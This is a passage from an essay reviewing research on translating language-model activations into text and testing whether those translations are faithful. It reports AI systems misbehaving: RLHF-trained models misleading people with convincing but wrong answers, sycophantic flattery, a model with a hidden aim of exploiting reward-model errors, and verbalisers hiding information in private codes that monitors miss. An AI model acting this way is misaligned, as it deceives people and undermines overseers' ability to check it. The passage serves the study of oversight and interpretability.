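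Two studies from 2026 suggest that the sources make this worse. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Many AI systems can read only the abstract because the rest is behind a paywall, so they may start from the stronger version of the claim. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" had become 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts since language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the drop, but the finding doesn't prove that it does.

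Translators of activations lose uncertainty too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence in its answer, using models that conceal a secret word. Asking the oracle for a numerical confidence gave no useful signal. Listing the possible words and having the oracle score each one worked much better, but an investigator can make such a list only if she already has a good idea of what the answer might be. Without a list, the best guide was how often twenty separate answers agreed.

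### Writing for the reader's approval

Chin-Yee told Healthcare in Europe that models may overgeneralise because the scientific writing they learn from does. Peters added that users probably like answers that sound helpful and widely applicable, and that models may learn this preference. These explanations could both be true, but better training texts would help only with the problem Chin-Yee describes.

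Developers train language models on people's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers of that kind. People usually prefer a true answer when they can check it, but when they can't, their preference depends on how convincing the answer is.

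*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how training models on human approval affects people's ability to judge their output. People had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

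The same pressure has since affected a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward had weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

The wording of a reader's question can also influence a translator's answer. Li and colleagues gave LIT the activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the currency. When they suggested the Hungarian forint but said they were not sure, LIT's output corrected them. When they said it *must* be the shekel, the output was that it "is indeed the Shekel". The risk that a translator will just confirm an investigator's theory is therefore greatest when she is confident of it.

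NLAs do not answer questions and are not rewarded for pleasing people, which is an advantage. But Claude wrote the examples for their warm start, and another language model often summarises their output. Both models have learned from human preferences.

### True statements, badly chosen

Recall that factor A raises the risk of a disease by 1 in three equally common groups and lowers it by 1 in people who have both B and C. Here are two accounts of that finding:

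- A raises the risk on average. It raises the risk in everyone without B, and in everyone without C.
- Among people with B, A makes no difference to the average risk. The same is true among people with C. In people with both, A lowers the risk.

Every sentence in both accounts is true. Among people with B, for instance, the effect is +1 for half and −1 for the other half, which averages zero. Yet a doctor who reads the first account will want to remove A from all her patients, while one who reads the second may see no reason to remove it from any. A checker who checks each claim will find no errors in either account. To find the fault, the checker has to ask which groups each account leaves out.

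A translator has even more freedom when its explanation is allowed a few errors. Suppose a bank's program rejects 30 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. The bank publishes a simple set of rules that agrees with the program on 90 of the 100 applicants. If the ten disagreements are all women whom the program rejected and the rules accept, the rules reject 20 women and 20 men. The bank then appears to treat both groups alike, and it can truthfully say that the rules match 90% of its decisions.

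Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues called this *fairwashing* in 2019. They built a system that searched many short lists of rules for ones that matched a program's decisions well but looked fairer than the program was. It found such lists for programs that predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Many different lists fitted the decisions about equally well, so the system could select a fairer-looking one without falsifying any particular rule.

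Language models' explanations of their own answers are similarly selective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. This pattern swayed the models' later answers, but their explanations never mentioned it and gave other plausible reasons. An NLA is a separate model that isn't justifying its own answer, and jaisood found that it could describe such an influence. But its description did not include whether the influence had changed the answer, which is what a reader most needs to know to understand why the model answered as it did.

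A translator with aims of its own could also select its statements deliberately, and checking them one at a time would not reveal it.

### Saying what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu showed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) why training on human judgements might not produce an honest translator, even if everyone involved did their best. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's cameras will record if the system takes certain actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good.

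Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video will look fine. The predictor may represent the diamond as gone, since this helps it predict what happens next, but only in its internal states. People therefore train a *reporter* to read those states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter is a translator, and the predictor's states are its source structure.

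The argument then runs as follows.

1. People can train the reporter only on cases where they think they know the answer.
2. One reporter that does well on these cases is a *direct translator*, which finds out what the predictor knows and says it.
3. Another is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.
4. In every case that people judge correctly, the two give the same answer, so training cannot tell them apart.
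5. When the thief uses the picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". People would not have included this case in the training, or would have labelled it wrongly.

Wrong labels make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people make mistakes on ten of a thousand training questions, training penalises the direct translator, but not the human simulator, on those ten.

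Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of remedies, and for each they looked for a conceivable case in which it would fail:

| Remedy | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Use AI assistance to help people judge harder cases | The reporter learns to simulate a person with that assistance, whom some cases still fool |
| Favour the simplest reporter | The predictor's concepts may be so foreign that translating them takes more rules than modelling a person's beliefs |
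| Favour the reporter that does the least computation, since simulating a person is slow | Translating from foreign concepts may be slower still |
| Penalise a reporter that works equally well with other predictors, since a human simulator needs to know only about people | Training may produce a human simulator that works with just one predictor |
| Reward answers that help another AI system work out what is happening | The two systems may hide the useful information in a private code |

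In 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but considered none of the proposals a complete solution.

The counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because the goal was a method that would work in the worst case. The table therefore shows that none of these remedies is guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. That depends on which reporter is easier to learn, which would have to be tested by experiment.

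Existing translators give some evidence on each side. The warm start of an NLA nearly trains a simulator on purpose, because the verbaliser learns to repeat what Claude inferred from the text. The penalty on false claims has a similar weakness, because it encouraged accuracy only on claims that a reader of the text could already judge. LIT's answers about the shuffled biographies also match what an outsider would have believed from the names alone.

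However, the main part of NLA training rewards reconstruction, without requiring a person or model to judge whether a description is true. In the Russian case, the descriptions named the language before anything in the prompt would have suggested it to a reader. A verbaliser that only repeated what readers would believe could not have done that.

The same obstacle makes it hard to measure how often translators behave in each way. Denamganaï separates truths about the input text, the hidden state and what the model is doing, such as what it plans. Researchers can inspect only the text. To label claims about the model's plans as true or false, an experiment has to assume that somebody already knows those plans. Leaving such claims out would exclude the ones that matter most for oversight.

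### What people choose to show

People decide what a translator works on and which of its translations others see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a model with a hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the *reward models* that score answers during training. One of the model's habits was to put chocolate in recipes. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model linked such habits to the errors in reward models. Descriptions of a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not this link, so a team that looked only at the later layer would have missed the cause of the habits.

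The choice of positions also affects what the reader sees. The same researchers checked descriptions from 50 random positions in each conversation for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a safety test. In one scenario, the model wrote that it was suspicious more often than the descriptions showed suspicion, apparently because the sample missed the short passages where it did so. Anthropic has released NLAs for open models, and anyone can run these on any text, but for Claude its paper presents excerpts that the researchers selected.

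Laboratories can also withhold the source. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Proving that the theory has a sound mathematical basis is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI released the model's full output for two other results that day but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. A committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with the proof, and its members said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

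Caution is reasonable, since a wrong proof of a famous problem could waste months of many experts' time. But five people can check only so much, and mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting three days later complained that such secrecy makes errors more likely and can give an illusion of progress. A reader who distrusts the summary of a published proof can at least search the proof for the step it describes, but at the end of October nobody outside OpenAI and its committee could do that for Yang–Mills.

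## If the original can be rebuilt from the explanation, is the explanation true?

Outsiders could not search the Yang–Mills proof because OpenAI had withheld it. Researchers who run a model can print any of its activations, but they cannot search an activation for a claim either, because it contains no text. With a natural language autoencoder, they can instead check how closely the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the verbaliser's description.

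This *round-trip test* needs no labels or human judges, so nobody has to know beforehand what an activation contains. It also avoids the way the reporter in the vault example could go wrong, because it doesn't score descriptions on whether they convince people. Since the reconstructor receives only the text, a good score shows that the text carries information about that particular activation.

But false sentences can carry information too. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan describes a party guest who asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" If the man's glass holds only water, the description is false, but the guest has still asked about a particular person, and somebody can answer.

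*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA. The input text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they still contain information a reconstructor can use, namely that the text reveals somebody's real name and that the name sounds a little like "Grizzell".

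Such errors are common. Lek and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the input text or had no support in it. Some of the unsupported claims may be about what the open model predicted would come next, which the input text can't confirm, so the figures may overstate how many claims were false. Yet when the same language model read only the descriptions, it picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

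If the round-trip test reliably penalised false claims, training on it should make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same in the NLAs for Claude. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different judges, so both findings may be right, but neither shows the expected decline.

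### Changing one claim at a time

A score for a whole description does not show which claims it depends on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this by changing one claim at a time. His score for a description *z* is

r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the version rebuilt from *z*. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and the floor is its average value when the reconstruction and the activation come from different texts. A score of 0 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a claim *c*, the measure is

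Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with *c* changed).

A claim is *grounded* if changing it lowers the description's score by more than some threshold, such as 0.05. Suppose a description scores 0.84. If changing "Seoul" to "Busan" lowers the score to 0.76, the claim about Seoul is grounded. If the score only falls to 0.83, it is not.

Dingeto applied the measure to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The average score was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The grounded share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10.

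The true share is probably higher than 2.1%, because the score responds weakly even to information that an activation contains. In one control, Dingeto added candidate topics to a description and ranked them by the resulting score. The score identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%. This correction is very rough because the control was a different task, but it suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded.

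The measure also depends on each edit changing only the intended claim. One language model changed more than that in nearly a third of its edits, and the extra changes made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto therefore used a different model, which made valid edits 99% of the time.

He also changed whole descriptions to find out what the score did depend on:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
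| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

The score mostly reflects the gist of a description. A paraphrase keeps the gist, removing all the content words destroys it, and changing one name hardly affects it.

The activation itself may lack the details. Simple probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the gist. So when the verbaliser invents a name, the activation often contains no correct name that conflicts with it, and the round-trip test doesn't penalise the invention. A faithful translator would leave the name out, but the verbaliser has learned to write detailed descriptions.

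Dingeto rewarded the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up, but his separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### Private codes

With real text, it is often unclear what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories made from a template, in which a character is in some place with some object, then does something and finds something. He took activations from before the last two events of each story, so he knew what they could and could not contain.

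One story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description scored 0.94:

| Claim in the description | What the story contained | Drop in score when the claim changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | A forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | A compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | She juggles, later in the story | 0.14 |
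| She finds a shell | She finds a bead, later in the story | 0.00 |

The only true claim was ungrounded, while three of the false ones were grounded. The reconstruction depended on the word "paint" more than on any other, but the activation couldn't have contained painting because the story had not yet mentioned it. The verbaliser and reconstructor must have been using the word to convey something else.

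Dingeto calls this a *private code*. Nobody designed it or rewarded it directly. Any word the verbaliser uses consistently can help the reconstructor, whatever the word means in English, just as "teapot" could come to stand for Korean history. Codes appeared in all five of his runs with ordinary training. In the affected parts of the story, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

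He exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbaliser's descriptions and so interpreted "market" in its ordinary sense. In the cases with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not simply due to the new reconstructor being worse at its task.

The evidence from full-sized NLAs is more reassuring. Besides their tests with paraphrases and French translations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the order of the fragments in each description. Shuffling also lowered the score only slightly, and none of these losses grew during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the score substantially, but it also removes ordinary information.

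These tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they are less likely to catch one like Mia's market. If "market" stands for a forest, the French "marché" may work just as well, because a reconstructor that understands French will treat the two words alike. An independent reconstructor is the better test for that kind of code.

Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin ran something close to that test on released NLAs, giving descriptions written by one model's verbaliser to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, although the switch cancelled roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. A different model can evidently recover much of what these descriptions convey. Private conventions could explain some of the loss, but so could ordinary differences between the two models.

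### Which activation, and what is true of it

Suppose somebody has to match ten descriptions with the ten conversations they came from. If the conversations are about different subjects, she only needs a rough idea of each subject. But if she has to decide which of two descriptions of the same conversation is true, and they differ by only one word, knowing the subject doesn't help.

Denamganaï calls the first task *identification* and the second *discrimination*. NLA training rewards a description when the original activation can be reconstructed from it. The training never compares that description with a false account of the same activation, so it doesn't specifically train the verbaliser to include the detail that would rule out the false account.

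He tested both tasks on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the NLA's own reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into a list of numbers, and the account whose numbers were closest to the real activation was chosen. This test is easier than a human reader's task, because a human reader never has the real activation to compare with, and because the reconstructor could decode any code it shared with the verbaliser.

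In the identification test, each of 40 descriptions was compared with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the right one won all 320 comparisons. In the discrimination test, another model rewrote descriptions to make one claim false. In one case it changed a single word, replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance. Across 35 conversations, the original beat the altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

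The geometry explains why a false word costs so little. The rebuilt activation typically misses the real one by an angle of 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, and almost entirely sideways, neither towards the real activation nor away from it. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is close enough at these angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees.

The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average increase Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. A description of another conversation increases the error by almost 24 degrees. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, so a true account can score worse than a false one that keeps almost the same wording.

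This result comes from one NLA and a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the NLA may have no ability to discriminate or a moderate one. There is some sign of a real ability, because descriptions with one word swapped mechanically, which doesn't necessarily make a claim false, lost to the original only about half the time.

A bigger problem is that Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's own descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. When the rewriting model changed a claim that was already false, the comparison was between two false claims. If this happened in half of the comparisons and the reconstructor performed at chance in those, its success rate in the others would have been about 70%. The experiment shows convincingly that a description can identify an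 activation perfectly even when a change to one of its claims goes almost undetected. It is weaker evidence about how well the score distinguishes true claims from false ones.

### What deletion and repetition reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the reconstruction score and truth. They deleted individual claims from descriptions written by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

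This is compatible with Dingeto's 2%, because deleting a claim and changing it test different things. Deleting "the text mentions a Korean king called Jungjong" also removes the information that the text is about Korean royalty. Changing the name to Sejong, another Korean king, keeps that information and alters only the name. A claim with wrong details can therefore still help the reconstruction if its theme is right.

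They also treat repetition as a sign of truth, because true claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring word-pieces. Information in the text can show up in many activations, whereas an invented detail tends to change from one description to the next. The real name invented for Jonn Hart changed even within a single description.

But the same verbaliser produced all of these descriptions from activations that share nearly all of their input, so they are not independent evidence.

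### Enough information is not a description

Šekrst and Geld object to the test itself, not just its poor sensitivity. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is described as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstruction.

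A description can also be true without explaining anything. Lindsey and colleagues found an internal state in Claude that represents Texas. It could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, but only the first helps a reader understand how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If the two phrases led to the same reconstruction, they would score the same on the test.

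They read the deletion experiment in the same way. If the score measured truth, they argue, all false claims should do equally badly, related to the text or not. But the related ones helped the reconstructor more, as you would expect if the score measured closeness to the subject. True claims would then do best simply because they are usually the closest. The experiment also deleted only claims about the input text, so it didn't test any claim about what a state does.

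Their argument is sound for a single description, because the score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't check what the model goes on to do. But their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the explanatory part is too strong. The test can favour true claims about what a model is doing, even though it never checks them directly. Suppose a model's activations differ between reading an apology and preparing to write one. A reconstructor that understands English will do better if the verbaliser correctly states which the model is doing. If the verbaliser gets this wrong, the reconstruction will move towards the wrong group of activations, and training will discourage the mistake.

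Rebuilding the original from an explanation supports the explanation's truth only if the activations differ according to what the model is doing and the words keep their usual meanings. Private codes violate the second condition, and a bad warm start, such as the false one that Zhang and Turner tried, can too. Reconstruction also doesn't support a claim about *why* the model is preparing an apology unless different reasons produce different activations.

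Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof and look for other evidence, as they did in the Russian case. Šekrst and Geld reply that such evidence is least available for hidden aims and deception, where people need it most. They suggest printing the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, so readers can tell which part the reconstruction score supports. This would be useful and take little effort, although someone would have to decide which part each claim belongs in.

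### Training on near-misses

Since NLA training never involves a false account of the same activation, Denamganaï proposes adding some. Training would use pairs of accounts that differ in one claim, and would penalise the NLA unless the true one scored higher by some margin *m*. A standard penalty for this kind of task is

max(0, m − s(true) + s(rival)),

where *s* is an account's score and the rival is the false account with the highest score. If the margin is 0.1, the true account scores 0.80 and the rival scores 0.79, the penalty is 0.09. It disappears once the rival's score falls to 0.70. A rival from a different conversation would usually score far below that already, so only near-misses teach the NLA anything new.

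Denamganaï has not yet trained an NLA this way, but one of his results suggests that the reconstructor's output may already contain the necessary information. A small classifier using that output separated original descriptions from superficially corrupted ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the usual similarity score. He has not tried the classifier on the rival descriptions that contain false claims.

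Training on near-misses requires someone to know which account is true. A language model can check claims about the input text against the text itself. It cannot check claims about a model's plans that way, so researchers would have to create the plan themselves, for example by giving the model an instruction and then removing it from the transcript. The round trip was attractive because it needed no labels, and training on near-misses gives up much of that advantage.

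In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a related method, training a translator to try to rebuild the input text from one activation. The translator makes eight attempts, and an automatic score measures how well each matches the real text's gist, details, names and numbers. Training then teaches the translator to favor the higher-scoring attempts. A separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so a person can check whether an error came from the translation or the answer.

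This recovered more information than the best earlier method, by up to 17 percentage points for questions about the gist and 9 for questions about details. It also made the writing repetitive. In one setup with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of very repetitive outputs rose from under 1% to 28%. The reward depends entirely on matching the text, so a translator trained this way should invent fewer names, but it isn't rewarded for reporting things the model has inferred that the text does not mention.

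### A reward for partial truths

The usual score can also fail to reward a true and informative description. Lek and colleagues show this with four equally likely activations, each of length 1, which point right, left, up and down. If the real one points right, the description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four.

But the reconstructor has to give a single answer. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down. With no description, the average error is (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. With the description "horizontal", it is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The verbaliser's true description doesn't reduce the error, because the average of left and right is no more informative than the average of all four directions.

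Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, the original could have pointed either up or right. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the description now improves the reconstruction and earns a reward. Training repeats this with different amounts of noise and still requires no labels.

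On three open models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs that the same team had trained. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower, at 72% versus 84% for Qwen, 61% versus 78% for Gemma, and 73% versus 81% for Apertus. That is a real improvement, but the text still did not support most claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording if it helps the reconstructor.

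### Changing the model instead of the translator

Dingeto concludes that the model under study should change, so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. His method, RECAP, adds simple probes during the model's training and minimises

L + w · P,

where *L* is the usual error in predicting the next word-piece, *P* is the probes' error in reading the chosen facts, and *w* sets how much the second error counts. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Because the model might adapt to these particular probes, Dingeto measured the results with new ones.

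RECAP worked almost perfectly on the template stories. New probes could read all the chosen facts, and the model's prediction error barely rose. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a readable record of which ones had recently appeared. Of a new NLA's claims that one of these words had appeared, 44% were right, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinary copy of the model. Many of the wrong claims still affected the reconstruction.

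The probes did much better than the descriptions. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, a probe on the RECAP model ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% on the ordinary copy. Dingeto also simulated someone inserting a false word into a description, chosen to lower the reconstruction score as little as possible. This avoided about 87% of the drop that a random false word would cause. Against these edits, a probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% on the ordinary copy. The probe is therefore much safer than the round trip for checking claims about the chosen words.

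Keeping 64 words readable lowered the model's probability for the correct next word-piece by about 1%, which could have been chance. With 512 words, the reduction was 13% to 18%. When Dingeto continued training without the added probes, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

RECAP has to be part of the model's training, so it can't help with a finished model that nobody is willing to retrain. It also protects only the facts on a list chosen beforehand. For words outside the list, the probes did no better than on an ordinary model. An investigator looking for something unexpected is unlikely to have put it on the list.

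A fact that a probe can read reliably may still have no effect on the model's answers. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

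## Can predictions and interventions test an explanation?

We can test whether an explanation of a model fits what the model does by giving someone the explanation and seeing whether it helps them predict the model's answers to new questions. We can also change the internal state that the explanation describes and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. A description can fail both tests even if it identifies an activation well enough to reconstruct it.

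### Predicting when a neuron is active

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested explanations of single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. A *neuron* is a unit that produces one number for each word-piece. One copy of GPT-4 wrote the labels and another used them to predict activity on new texts, an approach that Paulo and colleagues later applied to sparse autoencoder features. A label's *simulation score* was essentially the correlation between the neuron's predicted and real activity, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no relation. Just over 1,000 of the largest GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or more.

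A wrong label can score well too. Suppose a neuron responds only to years from 2000 onwards, but its label is "years". If the label is tested on recent news articles, where nearly every year mentioned is 2000 or later, it will score almost as well as the correct one. Jing Huang and colleagues looked for such errors later in 2023. They read each label as a claim that the neuron responds to every mention of a concept and to nothing else. Even the best-scoring labels had high error rates. When the researchers changed the neurons' activity directly, this had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

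### Predicting what a model will answer

In most of the more recent tests, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and has to predict the model's new answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it, and only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour. The predictor is usually another language model, because studies with people are hard to run at scale. The comparison matters because a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out.

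Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

where a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign, and had each model explain its answers. They then tested whether the explanations helped predict the model's answers to changed questions, which came from real records that differed from the original in one or two details. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be fully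 predicted. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and even perfect knowledge of its usual answers would have raised the gain only to 78%.

A wrong rule can still improve predictions on average. In the earlier example, factor A raises the risk of a disease in three of four equally common groups and lowers it in the fourth, people who have both B and C. Someone who guesses at random whether A raises or lowers a patient's risk will be right half the time. Once she has read "A raises the risk", she will be right 75% of the time. This gain of 50% is better than any model achieved in the study, yet all her predictions about people with both B and C are wrong. If that group made up only 2% of patients, the same rule would be right 98% of the time.

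Mayne and colleagues found real explanations that fail in this way. In one test, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle fits the first answer, so the swap was needed to show that it was not the whole rule. Across the models tested, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

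### Do translations of activations help?

These explanations came from the models that gave the answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on methods that read activations. They first needed many examples of real behaviour with known causes, so they built a system to find them. In this system, Claude Opus 4.6 looks through a model's answers for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

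One case involved a short piece of code that picks a random number. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, described the result of randomNum(10, 2) as a number from 2 to 9, but the code gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", which wrongly suggests the limits of a range. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

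Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as the predictor. It read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle or an NLA up to five times. The researchers measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability to an edit that substantially changed the behaviour than to one that did not. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, access to the tools changed this figure by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

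The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but it hardly ever connected them. A language model that checked the NLA descriptions found that they explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The predictor had to guess the connection from seeing both mentioned, which it could already do by reading the conversation.

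This is strong evidence against relying on current translators to explain why a model gave a particular answer. But the test covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off, and anyone with access to the model could try that edit without a translator. Translators may do better on questions that no edit can settle. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

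Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contribute as a source of ideas. NLA descriptions had led researchers to suspect that faulty training data caused one model to answer in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 included this kind of faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. A list of guesses does not show which one is right, so the NLA descriptions could still have helped researchers choose between them, but the prediction test suggests that the tools are bad at this.

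Mayne and colleagues found that models have a small advantage over outsiders in explaining their own behaviour. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain from the explanation fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, since each learned to predict the other as accurately as itself. The two experiments tested different skills, but both suggest that a good observer can also learn most of what a model can report about its own behaviour.

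### Replacing an internal state

Prediction leaves the model as it is. An *intervention* changes something inside it, which can separate explanations that fit all of its ordinary answers.

In the Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude's answer, "Austin", had at least two possible explanations. The model could have worked out "Texas" and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Only the first explains why the answer changed to "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California".

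Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard, with one reservation. Lindsey and colleagues found the Texas component in a substitute model, which they had trained to imitate Claude with parts that are easier to examine. A substitute can give the same answers as the original for different reasons. But the researchers measured how replacing the component affected Claude itself, and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that do not occur in Claude. The greater problem is that each prompt takes a great deal of human work.

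Atticus Geiger and colleagues gave this kind of test a general form in 2021. An explanation is written as a short calculation, H, with an intermediate result, V. It has to specify the location L in the network, N, where V is stored. An *interchange intervention* then uses two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*:

1. Run the network on *s* and record the numbers at L.
2. Run the network on *b*, but replace the numbers at L with the recorded ones before it continues.
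3. Do the same in the explanation, taking V from *s* and everything else from *b*.
4. Compare the two final answers.

The explanation is a *causal abstraction* of the network, for that choice of location, if the answers agree for every pair of inputs:

N(b, with L from s) = H(b, with V from s).

An explanation with several intermediate results has to pass when any combination of them is replaced, including when they come from different sources.

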